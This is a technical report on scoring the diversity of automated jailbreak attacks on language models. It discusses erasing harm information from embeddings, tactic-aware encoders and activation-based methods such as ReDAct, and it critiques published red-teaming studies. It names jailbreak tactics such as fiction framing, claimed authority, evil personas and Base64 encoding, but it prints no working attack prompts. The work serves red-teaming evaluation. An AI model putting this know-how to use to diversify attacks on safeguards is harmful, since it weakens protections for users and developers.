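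For $k$ labels, LEACE removes at most $k-1$ directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from a language model's embeddings, they removed 17 directions. An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the directions it uses, removed 360 and still left the parts of speech partly predictable. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from embeddings of short biographies, the accuracy of predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, so erasing one label need not do much damage to another. That took only one direction, though, and erasing a list of harms can take hundreds.

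A crossed design suits this method because each harm appears with every tactic equally often. The tactics therefore contribute the same amount to every harm's average and cancel out when one average is subtracted from another. In the four-coordinate example, the averages are $(3, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$ for phishing and $(0, 3, 0.5, 0.5)$ for car theft, which differ only in the harm coordinates. LEACE moves A and C to $(1.5, 1.5, 1, 0)$ and B and D to $(1.5, 1.5, 0, 1)$, so prompts with the same tactic now have the same embedding, whatever their harm.

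After LEACE, prompts with different tactics still have a similarity of $4.5/5.5 \approx 0.82$, because LEACE keeps the part that all the prompts share. The diversity score of the pair A and B is 0.1 before erasure, 1 after deleting both harm coordinates, and 0.18 after LEACE. Scores from two different erasers therefore can't be compared directly, just as raw scores can't be compared directly with erased ones.

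This probably helps explain why published scores move in opposite directions. When Beutel and colleagues use a projection to remove most of what all the example requests share, the untrained attacker's prompt-injection score rises from 0.23 to 0.78. When Song and colleagues use LEACE, every across-harm score falls.

### Whether equal averages are enough

The guarantee is about classifiers, while a diversity score averages similarities over pairs. The two are closely connected. Let $m_h$ be the average embedding of prompts for harm $h$. If a tester draws one prompt for harm $h$ and another, independently, for harm $h'$, the average dot product of their embeddings is

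$$\mathbb{E}[x \cdot x'] = m_h \cdot m_{h'}$$

After LEACE, every $m_h$ equals the overall average $\bar{x}$, so the average dot product between two prompts is $\|\bar{x}\|^2$ whether or not they share a harm. Any nonlinear trace of the harm also cancels out of this average.

The result is only approximate for the pairwise diversity score, because cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the embeddings, and these can still differ between harms after erasure. It does not hold for scores that use only the nearest neighbors, including the training rewards of both Beutel and colleagues and Song and colleagues. Prompts for one harm could still form small clusters around the common average, and their nearest neighbors would then mostly share that harm. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear or finer-grained information about the harm may remain. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any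 general method can remove all nonlinear traces without damaging the rest of the embedding.

The published HarmBench scores allow a rough check of whether erasure removed the harm. If it did, an attacker's across-harm score should be close to its within-harm score, unless the attacker chooses different tactics for different harms. Before erasure, the across-harm score is 0.155 to 0.270 higher for all ten attackers that Song and colleagues compare. After erasure, the two scores differ by at most 0.033 for eight of the ten. This is good evidence that LEACE removed most of the effect of harm on these averages.

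The exceptions are AutoDAN-Turbo, with a remaining difference of 0.066, and ActorAttack, with 0.144. These attackers may adapt their approach to the harm, or the eraser may have left some of the harm in their embeddings. Song and colleagues fit one eraser to the attacks of all ten attackers, which equalizes the harm averages for the combined set but not for each attacker. An attacker that expresses harms in an unusual way can therefore keep some of the harm in its embeddings. Fitting a separate eraser for each attacker would remove this remainder, but the attackers' scores would no longer be on the same scale.

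### What erasure adds in training

Song and colleagues also tested a training reward that uses embedding distance without erasure. They trained versions of their attacker with different rewards and scored five attacks on each of 30 HarmBench harms. The table shows within-harm scores on the halved scale, computed without erasure.

| Diversity reward in training | Within-harm score |
| --- | --- |
| Broad strategies only, no distance between texts | 0.1770 |
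| Broad strategies and embedding distance, no erasure | 0.2201 |
| Broad strategies and embedding distance after erasure | 0.2594 |
| Broad strategies and overlap of short word sequences | 0.2600 |
| Broad strategies and Self-BLEU, another measure of word overlap | 0.2529 |

Embedding distance adds 0.043 to the score without erasure and 0.082 with it, so erasure roughly doubles the contribution. This is better evidence than comparing erased scores, because the evaluation includes neither the erasure nor the encoder used in training.

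Erasure matters even though all the attacks in a pair ask for the same harm, because an attacker can also gain distance by mentioning the harm less. In the four-coordinate encoder, a fiction prompt that barely mentions phishing might be at $(0.3, 0, 1, 0)$. Its similarity to A is 0.58, so the attacker gains 0.42 in distance by mentioning the harm less and only 0.1 by changing the tactic. After the harm coordinates are deleted, mentioning the harm less no longer adds distance.

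Removing the erasure changes the score by 0.039, not much more than the 0.031 change from using 20 broad strategies instead of seven. Replacing the model that judges an attack's effectiveness changes it by 0.010. The table has no measure of spread, so although the erasure's effect is plausible, confirming it would take repeated runs.

A reward based on word overlap, which uses no embeddings, produced the same diversity of short word sequences as erasure. Counting shared words would therefore have been enough if the only aim were to raise this score. Song and colleagues still prefer embeddings because the attacks trained on word overlap succeeded less often. None of these rows includes a count of distinct tactics, so they don't show whether erasure made the attacker use more tactics or only vary its text more.

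### Subtracting the plain request

A tester who has the plain request behind each attack can subtract its embedding from the full prompt's embedding instead of fitting an eraser. The result is the *difference vector*. In the four-coordinate example, the plain phishing request is $(3, 0, 0, 0)$, so A's difference vector is $(0, 0, 1, 0)$. C's difference vector is the same, because subtracting the plain car theft request removes the car theft component.

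Real encoders complicate this because many of them scale every embedding to length 1. When a tactic takes up part of that length, less is left for the request, and subtracting the full request removes too much. Suppose the plain request and the prompt have a cosine similarity of $c$, and whatever the tactic adds is at right angles to the request. If different harms are also at right angles to each other, as are different tactics, the difference vectors have these similarities:

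$$\text{same harm, different tactic: } \frac{1-c}{2} \qquad \text{same tactic, different harm: } \frac{1+c}{2}$$

Hossain and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.63 for fluent reframings. At that similarity, the formulas give about 0.19 for a shared harm and 0.81 for a shared tactic, so the difference vectors clearly group by tactic. For Base64 they found 0.11, which gives 0.45 and 0.55. The Base64 prompt's embedding had almost no trace of the request, so subtracting the whole request mostly added its negative. Subtracting only $c$ times the request would avoid this, since it removes just the part that the prompt contains.

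The clearest evidence that difference vectors group by tactic comes from chat models' internal activations rather than from sentence embeddings. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* used 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and plotted the differences for the most effective types in each of four chat models. The differences formed a cluster for each type, and related types were close together in the two Vicuna models. Jailbreaks that assign the model an evil persona were near each other, as were those based on fiction. This was less clear in the other two models.

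These differences are also similar across jailbreak types. The peer-reviewed 2026 version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* averages the differences for each type and finds a mean cosine similarity between types of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful translation into Italian are much less similar to the jailbreak vectors, so the overlap isn't just a general property of activations. A diversity score based on these averages would give two different tactics only about 0.34 to 0.51. A tester could also subtract the average difference for all jailbreaks, to leave only what distinguishes one type from another.

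Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, provide a test on embeddings of ordinary instructions. They took 12,000 instructions, such as requests for code or stories, and had a language model rewrite each one with five strategies:

- paraphrasing it
- adding irrelevant background
- changing its format or tone
- making it vaguer
- adding typing errors

This experiment crosses rewriting strategies with harmless tasks instead of harms. Subtracting each original's embedding from its rewrite's gave differences that formed distinct clusters by strategy in a two-dimensional plot. The average cosine similarity between different strategies was only about 0.22.

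This supports the idea that a rewriting strategy shifts embeddings in a similar way across many tasks. But low similarity between strategies isn't sufficient evidence without comparing it to the similarity between rewrites that apply the same strategy to different instructions, and a plot gives only a rough idea of that. Two of the strategies are also easy to detect, because typing errors and irrelevant background leave obvious marks in any text.

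The sizes of the shifts are less encouraging for a diversity score. Typing errors moved the embedding by 0.36 on average, while vaguer wording moved it by only 0.07. An attacker could therefore gain more distance by misspelling words than by changing how it presents a request. If the tester scales the difference vectors to equal length, as cosine similarity does, a shift of 0.07 counts as much as one of 0.36. This stops misspellings from dominating the score, but it also magnifies any noise in the small shifts.

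### When tactics go with particular harms

Erasure works best when harm and tactic are independent, as they are in a crossed design, but real attackers often choose tactics to suit the harm. Suppose that 80 percent of phishing prompts use fiction and 80 percent of car theft prompts use claimed authority. The average embedding of a phishing prompt then shifts toward fiction, and LEACE removes this shift as part of the harm.

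To see the effect, place the prompts on a line with fiction at +1 and claimed authority at −1. To make the harm averages equal, LEACE moves every phishing prompt 0.6 toward claimed authority and every car theft prompt 0.6 toward fiction:

| Prompt | Harm | Tactic | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Phishing email | Fiction | +1 | +0.4 |
| B | Phishing email | Claimed authority | −1 | −1.6 |
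| C | Car theft | Fiction | +1 | +1.6 |
| D | Car theft | Claimed authority | −1 | −0.4 |

A and C both use fiction but are now 1.2 apart, while A and D use different tactics and are 0.8 apart. The diversity score after erasure would therefore be higher for A and C. In this example, the order reverses when more than 75 percent of the prompts for each harm use that harm's most common tactic.

A better eraser can't fully solve this. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves a general version of this result for two labels with two values each, where one label is erased and the other kept. In the jailbreak case, the two harms use the tactics in different proportions. If the average embeddings of the tactics still differ after erasure, the different proportions alone would make the harm averages differ too. But erasure has made the harm averages equal, so a remaining difference between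 harms among prompts with the same tactic must offset the effect of the proportions. Any eraser that equalizes the harm averages must therefore either remove the linear signal of the tactic or leave some of the harm signal among prompts with the same tactic.

He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings. They used 85 pairs of facial attributes and four encoders, and in every encoder some of the erased attribute remained within groups after LEACE. In embeddings of hospital X-rays, they tried to erase the presence of a chest tube while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict and still left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. These effects may differ in size for text, but the proof applies to any embedding.

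Their alternative equalizes the averages within each group separately. For jailbreaks, this means removing the differences between harms among fiction prompts, then among prompts that claim authority, and so on. The tester needs tactic labels to fit this eraser but not to apply it, so labeling a sample could be enough. In their X-ray test, this method recovered most of the lost accuracy.

With many tactics, this could remove too much. For $k$ harms and $m$ tactics, the eraser may need to remove up to $m(k-1)$ directions. With the 520 harms in AdvBench and seven broad tactics, that is 3,633 directions, more than the 3,072 coordinates of text-embedding-3-large. The number is much smaller if changing the harm shifts the embedding the same way for every tactic, because the tactics then share the same 519 directions.

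Another option is to fit an ordinary eraser to a crossed set and then apply it to the attackers' prompts. The tactics cancel out of the harm averages in the crossed set, so the eraser wouldn't treat differences in tactic as differences in harm. However, the eraser's guarantee would no longer cover the prompts the tester wants to score.

### Too many harms and too few prompts

Erasing a list of harms can remove one direction from the embedding for each harm. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Song and colleagues use for scoring, has 384 directions, too few for the 520 harms in AdvBench. Erasing the 159 HarmBench harms would remove up to 158 directions, or 41 percent. If the differences between tactics were spread evenly over all directions, losing 41 percent of the directions would also remove 41 percent of those differences' squared length. For text-embedding-3-large, erasing all 520 AdvBench harms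 would remove up to 17 percent of the directions.

The projection that Beutel and colleagues use has the same drawback, which grows with the size of the batch. Text-embedding-ada-002 has 1,536 coordinates. A batch with all 654 requests from their jailbreak test set would remove up to 43 percent of the directions, while a batch of 50 would remove about 3 percent. Two testers who score the same attacks in batches of different sizes could therefore get different results.

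The eraser also needs enough prompts for each harm, because averaging over $m$ prompts with randomly chosen tactics doesn't cancel the tactics completely. About $1/m$ of the squared length of the tactic part remains, which is a tenth with ten prompts per harm and half with two. An eraser that removes the differences between these averages therefore also removes part of the tactic.

During training, Song and colleagues recompute the harm directions every 20 steps from at most 500 current attacks. They use only two attacks per harm, so half of the tactic part remains in the averages. The first eraser uses ten attacks per harm, but for 104 harms that are not among the 416 used in training. Until the first update, it can remove the training harms only where they lie along the same directions as those 104.

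Even for the harms it covers, an eraser can leave traces in new prompts. He and colleagues calculate that when the original signal is strong, the squared difference that remains between averages grows in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the number of prompts used for fitting. This ratio is about 3 for the first eraser, which has 3,072 coordinates and 1,040 fitting prompts. Fitting an eraser to the same prompts that the tester scores avoids the problem, but it makes the harm averages equal by construction, so a check on those prompts would be weak evidence of how well the eraser works on others.

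### The wording that remains

An eraser that removed only the harm would leave the wording as well as the tactic. The crossed experiment gives an idea of how much wording would remain. With the Déjà Vu tactics and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, wording alone accounts for a distance of 0.283, and changing the tactic adds 0.068.

If erasure removed exactly the harm's contribution, two prompts with the same tactic would still be 0.283 apart on this scale, and two with different tactics would be 0.351 apart. An attacker that always uses the same tactic would then have 81 percent of the score of one that never repeats a tactic. Before erasure, it has at least 91 percent. For the PAP tactics and text-embedding-3-large, where the tactic has the most effect, the share after perfect erasure would be 71 percent. (These percentages assume that the effects of harm and tactic add up and that erased embeddings have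 similar lengths.)

Erasing the harm would therefore increase the relative effect of tactics, but differences in wording would still account for most of the score. This fits the low scores after erasure for ADV-LLM, whose attacks vary little in wording or tactic. An attacker that rewrites one tactic in many ways would be much harder to detect.

It also worsens the problem of evaluating an attacker on the quantity it was rewarded for, because an attacker trained to increase distance after erasure can do so by changing only the wording. This applies both to the scores Beutel and colleagues report for their own method and to CoFiBreak's erased scores.

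The crossed set could also test the eraser. A tester could fit the eraser to half of the prompts for each combination of harm and tactic, then recompute the average similarities on the other half. If the eraser works, sharing a harm should no longer affect similarity, so $s_{HT}$ should be about equal to $s_T$, and $s_H$ about equal to $s_N$, the average for pairs that share neither. The eraser must also preserve the tactic, so $s_T$ should remain clearly above $s_N$. An eraser that meets only the first condition has removed the tactic along with the harm.

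## Encoders and inputs designed to represent the tactic

Even a perfect harm eraser would leave differences in wording, because it only removes information about harm from existing embeddings. A tester can also change how the embeddings are made by encoding a description of the tactic instead of the prompt, giving the encoder an instruction about what to represent, or training it on pairs of prompts that share a tactic but ask for different things.

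### Embedding a description of the tactic

General-purpose encoders respond mainly to what a text is about. A description such as "presents the request as part of a story" is about a tactic, so its nearest neighbors should be descriptions of similar tactics. If the description leaves out the request and the details of the story, they don't reach the encoder.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) was an early large-scale use of this idea. Its researchers read about 200 jailbreaks that ordinary users had typed into chatbots and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then extracted the plain request from each of 16,854 such prompts and listed the tactics used, defining any that were new. The researchers embedded the definitions with an open encoder, Nomic Embed, and clustered them at a threshold of 0.75. The 105,438 tactics GPT-4 listed fell into 5,688 clusters.

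GPT-4 had the plain request in its input while it looked for tactics, and some of the published definitions name the harm. The handwritten list also mixes harm with tactic. It separates role play as a sexual character from role play as an evil chatbot, though the two differ mainly in what the model is supposed to produce. Another entry is making a rare harmful request, which describes the harm rather than a technique.

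Naming the harm doesn't always spoil the clustering. In one published cluster, on euphemisms, three of the five definitions mention sexual content, but the cluster also includes a general definition about coded language. In other clusters, the encoder also responds to stock phrases in the definitions. One contains definitions about adopting a role, using a narrative structure and disguising a request, which seem to have little in common except the phrase "harmful content". These few examples don't show how common either problem is.

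The number of clusters is also hard to interpret as a number of tactics. The researchers ran the same analysis on 398 prompts that draw on PAP's 40 persuasion techniques and found 118 clusters. Some of the extra clusters may represent other tactics, since a persuasive prompt can also contain a story or a formatting trick. But others probably exist because GPT-4 defined the same technique in several ways.

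Even so, counting clusters can reveal differences that the pooled similarity of the prompts misses. The table compares successful attacks on the chat model Vicuna-7B. The second column averages over all harms together, and the third over the first five successes.

| Attacker | Similarity, all harms pooled | Similarity, first five successes | Tactic clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildTeaming | 0.527 | 0.722 | 55 |
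| PAIR | 0.530 | 0.790 | 27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.969 | 0.972 | 36 |

WildTeaming and PAIR have almost identical pooled similarity, but WildTeaming has twice as many tactic clusters. The similarity among their first five successes also differs, but by less. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared CoFiBreak with SEMA. However, the cluster count favors WildTeaming because it draws its tactics from the collection that the researchers had mined.

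AutoDAN's result is more puzzling because its prompts are nearly copies of each other, yet they have more tactic clusters than PAIR's much more varied prompts. A long template can combine many tactics, which may be the whole explanation. GPT-4 may also have described the same template differently each time, which would make part of the count noise. Having GPT-4 describe one prompt 20 times would show how many clusters come from noise alone.

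(AutoDAN also provides a real case of a template outweighing the request. Pooling attacks on different harms lowers the average similarity by only 0.003, so the request hardly affects the embedding.)

The attacking model can also write the description of its tactic. In *Metis*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 to embed the strategies that an attacking model wrote before each prompt. Strategies for the same task against different target models were 0.427 apart on average. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker forms distinct strategies for different defenses.

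The harm can't explain this distance, because the task is the same in every comparison. But a language model that writes a strategy twice will rarely use the same words, and Zhou and colleagues don't compare the 0.427 with the distance between two runs against one target. If two such runs were also about 0.4 apart, the 0.427 would not be evidence of adaptation. They also cite high diversity across tasks, which is harder to interpret because differences in harm can affect the distance whenever a strategy mentions its task.

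A strategy that the attacker writes is also only a plan, and the prompt may not carry it out. Two plans that sound different can also lead to almost the same prompt. This would matter most if someone rewarded an attacker for the distance between its strategies, because it could then earn the reward just by rewording the plan. It is safer to get descriptions from a separate model that is given only the finished prompt.

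Two checks would show whether descriptions work. The first is to have someone guess the harm from the description alone. If the guesses are better than chance, either the description still contains the harm or the tactic itself reveals it. The second is to describe each prompt in the crossed set of Song and colleagues, embed the descriptions and recompute $s_{HT}$, $s_H$, $s_T$ and $s_N$. No one seems to have published either check.

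### Instructing the encoder

Some recent encoders accept an instruction along with the text. They are trained on many tasks, each with its own instruction, so the same text can have different neighbors under different instructions. A tester could instruct such an encoder to represent a prompt's technique and ignore its subject, without needing labels, further training or a second model.

A higher $s_T$ does not by itself show that an instruction has improved how the encoder represents tactics. Suppose the instruction only adds the same vector to every embedding, and that this vector has length 1 and is at right angles to all of them. If the original embeddings also have length 1, every similarity $s$ becomes $(s+1)/2$. In the crossed experiment with the Déjà Vu tactics and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, $s_T$ would rise from 0.347 to 0.674, but $s_H$ would also rise, from 0.649 to 0.825, and would still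 be higher than $s_T$.

There doesn't appear to be a published test of instructed encoders on jailbreak tactics. The closest work is Damianakis and Psounis's study of prompt injections, in which an instructed encoder rarely matched techniques across benchmarks. They had removed the requests from their templates, so their result doesn't show whether an instruction can reduce the harm's effect on the embedding.

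The crossed set would make this easy to test. The same encoder could embed the same prompts under two instructions, one asking for the technique and the other for the request. If the encoder follows these instructions, $s_T - s_H$ should be clearly higher under the first than under the second. Nearly equal values would mean that the encoder does not respond to the difference between the instructions.

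### Choosing the training pairs

Contrastive training can change what an encoder represents, as the experiments on writing style showed. For tactics, the most useful training example is a triplet from the crossed grid. For example, the anchor could be prompt A, a phishing request presented as fiction. The positive would then be C, the car theft request presented as fiction, and the negative would be B, the phishing request with claimed authority. An ordinary encoder places A closer to B than to C, so this triplet trains it to reverse that ordering.

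Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, built triplets like this for opinions in online debates. They wanted the distance between two statements to reflect whether the same person would agree with both. Each triplet has a statement, a second that takes the same position in different words, and a third that keeps the wording but reverses the position. The table shows how often four encoders placed the matching opinion closer, on 875 of these triplets and on real votes.

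| Encoder | Real votes | Triplets that set wording against opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

Every encoder does better than chance on real votes, but none does on the triplets, where two are almost always wrong. Blair and colleagues conclude that the encoders' apparent success on real votes comes almost entirely from people with similar opinions using similar words. The same thing could happen with jailbreaks. If an attacker mostly uses fiction for one harm and claimed authority for another, an encoder that responds only to the harm will appear to recognize the tactic. The distances in *Metis* come from the encoder in the last row, so its result here is also a reason for caution about them.

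Blair and colleagues also prove that training on such triplets pushes in the right direction. Split each embedding into a part that carries the wanted information and a part that carries everything else. The difference between the anchor's similarity to the positive and its similarity to the negative is then

$$\Delta_{\text{wanted}} + \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary cosine similarity and a smaller $\lambda$ gives the rest less weight. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\text{difference}})$. Suppose that, for any given values of the wanted parts, the rest never favors the positive on average and sometimes favors the negative. At $\lambda = 0$ the average loss then already slopes upward, and because it is convex in $\lambda$, it keeps rising from there. Every $\lambda$ from 0 up to 1 therefore gives a lower loss than 1 itself.

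In the four-coordinate encoder used to explain harm erasure, the harm had a weight of 3 and the tactic a weight of 1. The triplet A, C, B then has $\Delta_{\text{wanted}} = 0.1$ and $\Delta_{\text{rest}} = -0.9$, so ordinary cosine similarity gives $-0.8$ and ranks B first. C ranks first only when $\lambda$ is below 1/9. Since $\lambda$ multiplies a product of two coordinates, each harm coordinate must shrink to less than a third of its size, which gives the harm less weight than the tactic.

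Negatives that share the anchor's harm matter because they are the ones an ordinary encoder gets wrong. With the Déjà Vu similarities for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a temperature of 0.1 in the InfoNCE loss, a single negative of this kind gives a loss of about 3.07, compared with 0.41 to 0.69 for one that shares neither harm nor tactic. Training on random negatives would therefore reduce the effect of the harm much less. Wegmann and colleagues similarly found that, for style, negatives from the same conversation worked much better than random ones.

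Retraining the encoder may be unnecessary where enough labels exist. Blair and colleagues report that when they have people's votes on a topic, keeping only a few directions of the unchanged embedding works better than full training. For jailbreaks, this would mean keeping the directions in which the tactics' averages differ. Seven broad tactics give at most six such directions. Harm erasure on AdvBench, by contrast, may have to remove 519 directions and keeps most of the wording. However, a tactic missing from the labels may lie outside the kept directions, and the score would then not reflect it.

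Nobody seems to have published a sentence encoder trained on labels for jailbreak tactics, or applied the existing style encoders to jailbreaks. The closest work uses the internal activations of chat models.

### Separating goal and framing in activations

Farzam and colleagues trained a small network, ReDAct, to split an activation into a vector for the goal and a vector for the framing. Some goals are harmless, but for a harmful prompt the goal is what this report calls the harm. The training data began with published jailbreaks and harmless requests. GPT-4.1 then rewrote prompts, changing either the goal or the framing and keeping the other fixed. This gave 5,286 prompts, and adding the plain requests brought the total to 6,269.

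The prompts form 86,824 pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing. The average prompt appears in about 29 of the same-framing pairs, so the data contain much less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

ReDAct takes an activation $\Phi$ from one layer of a chat model, which stays unchanged. Two output heads, each a small neural network, compute a goal vector $v_g$ and a framing vector $v_f$, and a third network tries to reconstruct $\Phi$ from both. Training minimizes

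$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{framing}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$$

The parts do different jobs:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{goal}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{framing}}$ are InfoNCE losses. The first pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal, and the second does the same for framing.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$ is the average of $(v_g \cdot v_f)^2$, which is zero when the two vectors for each prompt are at right angles.
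- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the average squared error of the reconstruction. It stops the heads from discarding information.

Farzam and colleagues also tried adding a classifier that uses each head's output to predict the factor the head should not encode, such as the goal from the framing vector, and training the head to make that classifier fail.

The orthogonality loss does not guarantee that the framing head leaves out the goal, because the loss can be zero even when each head's output fully identifies the goal. Suppose that $v_g = (1, 0)$ and $v_f = (0, 1)$ for every phishing prompt, and $v_g = (-1, 0)$ and $v_f = (0, -1)$ for every car theft prompt. The two vectors are at right angles in both cases, but either one is enough to identify the goal.

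The theory has the same gap. Farzam and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a temperature approaching zero, each head contains all the information about its own factor. They don't prove that it contains nothing about the other factor. They deliberately allow some leakage because goals and framings don't combine freely, and they adjust the amount through the weight on the orthogonality loss.

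The reconstruction loss also makes a clean separation harder. A prompt's activation depends on its wording and length as well as its goal and framing, and to reconstruct it, the heads have to store those details in either the goal vector or the framing vector. Some may end up in the framing vector. This may not harm jailbreak detection, but a diversity score based on that vector would then reflect differences in wording, which also remain after harm erasure.

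### How far the heads separate

Farzam and colleagues measure the separation with $\eta^2$, the share of the variance that a label explains. For vectors $v_i$ with overall average $\bar v$, and groups $k$ of $n_k$ prompts with averages $\bar v_k$, a natural definition is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_k n_k \,\|\bar v_k - \bar v\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i - \bar v\|^2}$$

This measure is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when all the vectors within each group are identical. In the four-coordinate encoder, it is 0.9 for harm and 0.1 for tactic. An ideal framing head would have a high value for framing and one near 0 for goal. The table gives the reported values.

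| Chat model | Goal head: goal | Goal head: framing | Framing head: goal | Framing head: framing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
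| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

On Llama-3-8B, framing explains 22 percent of the variance in the framing head and the goal explains 18 percent. Framing also explains more in the other models, by 2 to 9 percentage points, except in the appendix's figures for Mistral-7B, where the goal explains slightly more. Those figures contradict the main text, and Farzam and colleagues don't explain why. In most models, the goal head separates the two factors much better than the framing head does, as one would expect if the goal is easier to represent than the framing.

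The $\eta^2$ values are hard to interpret without knowing the chance level, the average value for randomly assigned labels. For $G$ groups and $n$ prompts, this is $(G-1)/(n-1)$, because even meaningless groups differ a little by chance. Farzam and colleagues added 983 plain requests. If each is a separate goal, the chance level for goal is $982/6268 \approx 0.16$, so the 0.18 for goal in the framing head could be almost entirely chance. If many of those requests repeat the same 200 goals, the chance level is only 0.03 and most of the 0.18 is real leakage. The chance level for the 0.22 for framing is also unclear, because the number of framings isn't reported. Shuffling the labels and recomputing $\eta^2$ would give the chance level for both values.

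A comparison with the original activations is also missing. Farzam and colleagues say that ReDAct leaks less than a randomly initialized network, but they give no figures for that network. Figures for how much framing and goal explain in the original activations, before any training, would be more useful. The training would have achieved nothing if those values were already 0.22 and 0.18, but a great deal if they were 0.05 and 0.40.

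The paper also doesn't describe a separate set of prompts for computing $\eta^2$, so the heads may have seen the same prompts during training. One experiment holds out categories of goal, but only when setting up the jailbreak detector that uses the framing head, so it doesn't show whether a head trained on some goals can separate the framing of prompts with new goals.

### Same framing is not the same tactic

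Even a perfect framing head might be unsuitable for counting tactics. In this dataset, two prompts have the same framing if they share a particular narrative, style and tone. Of two published examples with the same goal, one presents it as research for a movie script and the other as material for a cyberpunk story. Both use fiction, but they count as different framings, so training pushes them apart. An attacker that invents a new story for every prompt would appear very diverse when measured with this head, even if its only tactic was fiction.

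A head could also recognize the same-framing pairs by their shared text rather than their tactic. Farzam and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to keep the length and structure roughly similar when it changed the goal, and both prompts in their main example open with the same 13 words about a trusted adviser and a close friend. Grouping the framings into broader tactics before forming the pairs would address both problems without new prompts, but the full dataset isn't public.

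ReDAct's negatives could also be better. It trains on batches of eight, so each prompt is compared with at most seven others, and the described method does not select negatives with the same goal as the prompt. If the batches mix many goals, most negatives differ from the prompt in both goal and framing, so they do little to train the head to ignore the goal.

To use ReDAct for a diversity score, a tester would have to combine many framing vectors into one for the whole prompt, because ReDAct works on the activation for each token. The tester would also need access to a chat model's activations and would have to choose a model and layer, since the separation varies with both. The losses don't depend on any of this, so someone could train the same heads on the output of an ordinary sentence encoder and get one framing vector per prompt.

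### The labels determine what distance means

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, show how much training labels can change the distances between an encoder's embeddings. To detect harmful prompts, they fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 by pulling together pairs of harmful prompts and pairs of harmless ones, and pushing harmful and harmless prompts apart.

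After this training, the silhouette score for separating harmful from harmless prompts in the WildGuardMix collection was 0.91 out of a possible 1. A prompt was roughly a tenth as far from others with its own label as from those with the opposite label. Among clusters of harmful prompts, the score was only 0.22.

Training an encoder to treat any two harmful prompts as a matching pair, whatever their harms and tactics, suits a detector. It would ruin a diversity score because it removes the differences that the score should measure. A varied attack set and a repetitive one could both end up in the same small region of the embedding space.

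Qiu and Li then continued training with different labels. They divided the harmful prompts into clusters with k-means and trained the encoder to separate those clusters while still keeping harmful prompts away from harmless ones. After five rounds, the score among harmful clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.89, and the score for harmful against harmless fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The scores moved in the same directions on a second dataset, BeaverTails. The encoder and the texts did not change, so the new training pairs must have caused the shift.

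The clusters behind the 0.89 score came from the encoder's own embeddings, and training then exaggerated whatever differences those embeddings already contained, so the score doesn't show that the encoder had found the tactics. If an ordinary encoder groups prompts by harm, this training would strengthen that grouping. The same risk applies to any tactic labels based on embedding distance, including the seven families Tava assigned by nearest description. Labels for training a tactic-aware encoder should come from the design of a crossed set or from people.

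### A fair test of a tactic-aware encoder

A crossed set provides both training and test pairs, but the test should use harms and tactics that the encoder hasn't seen. Testing on new harms with old tactics shows whether the encoder recognizes a familiar tactic around an unfamiliar request. Testing on new tactics as well shows whether it has learned something general about tactics or only the ones in its training data. The second test matters more for red teaming, because a diversity score should go up when an attacker invents a new tactic.

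Suppose the set has 50 harms and nine tactics, with two prompts for each combination. Holding out 20 harms and three tactics leaves 120 prompts whose harm and tactic are both new. These form 60 pairs that share both harm and tactic, 240 that share only the harm, 2,280 that share only the tactic and 4,560 that share neither. All four averages are needed, since a high $s_T$ is hard to interpret without $s_N$ for comparison.

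The thousands of pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they involve only three new tactics. If two of those happen to be similar, the result could change a lot. Dividing the nine tactics into three groups and holding out each group in turn would test every tactic once as a new one. Holding out whole families of tactics would also be better, because otherwise the encoder might train on a tactic very similar to one that is supposed to be new.

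On the new prompts, three quantities would show what the encoder has learned:

- $s_T - s_N$ is the effect of sharing a tactic when the harms differ. It should be large.
- $s_H - s_N$ is the effect of sharing a harm when the tactics differ. It should be close to zero.
- $(s_{HT} - s_H)/(1 - s_H)$ is the share of the distance between two prompts for one harm that comes from the tactic and not from wording. It should be well above its value for an ordinary encoder.

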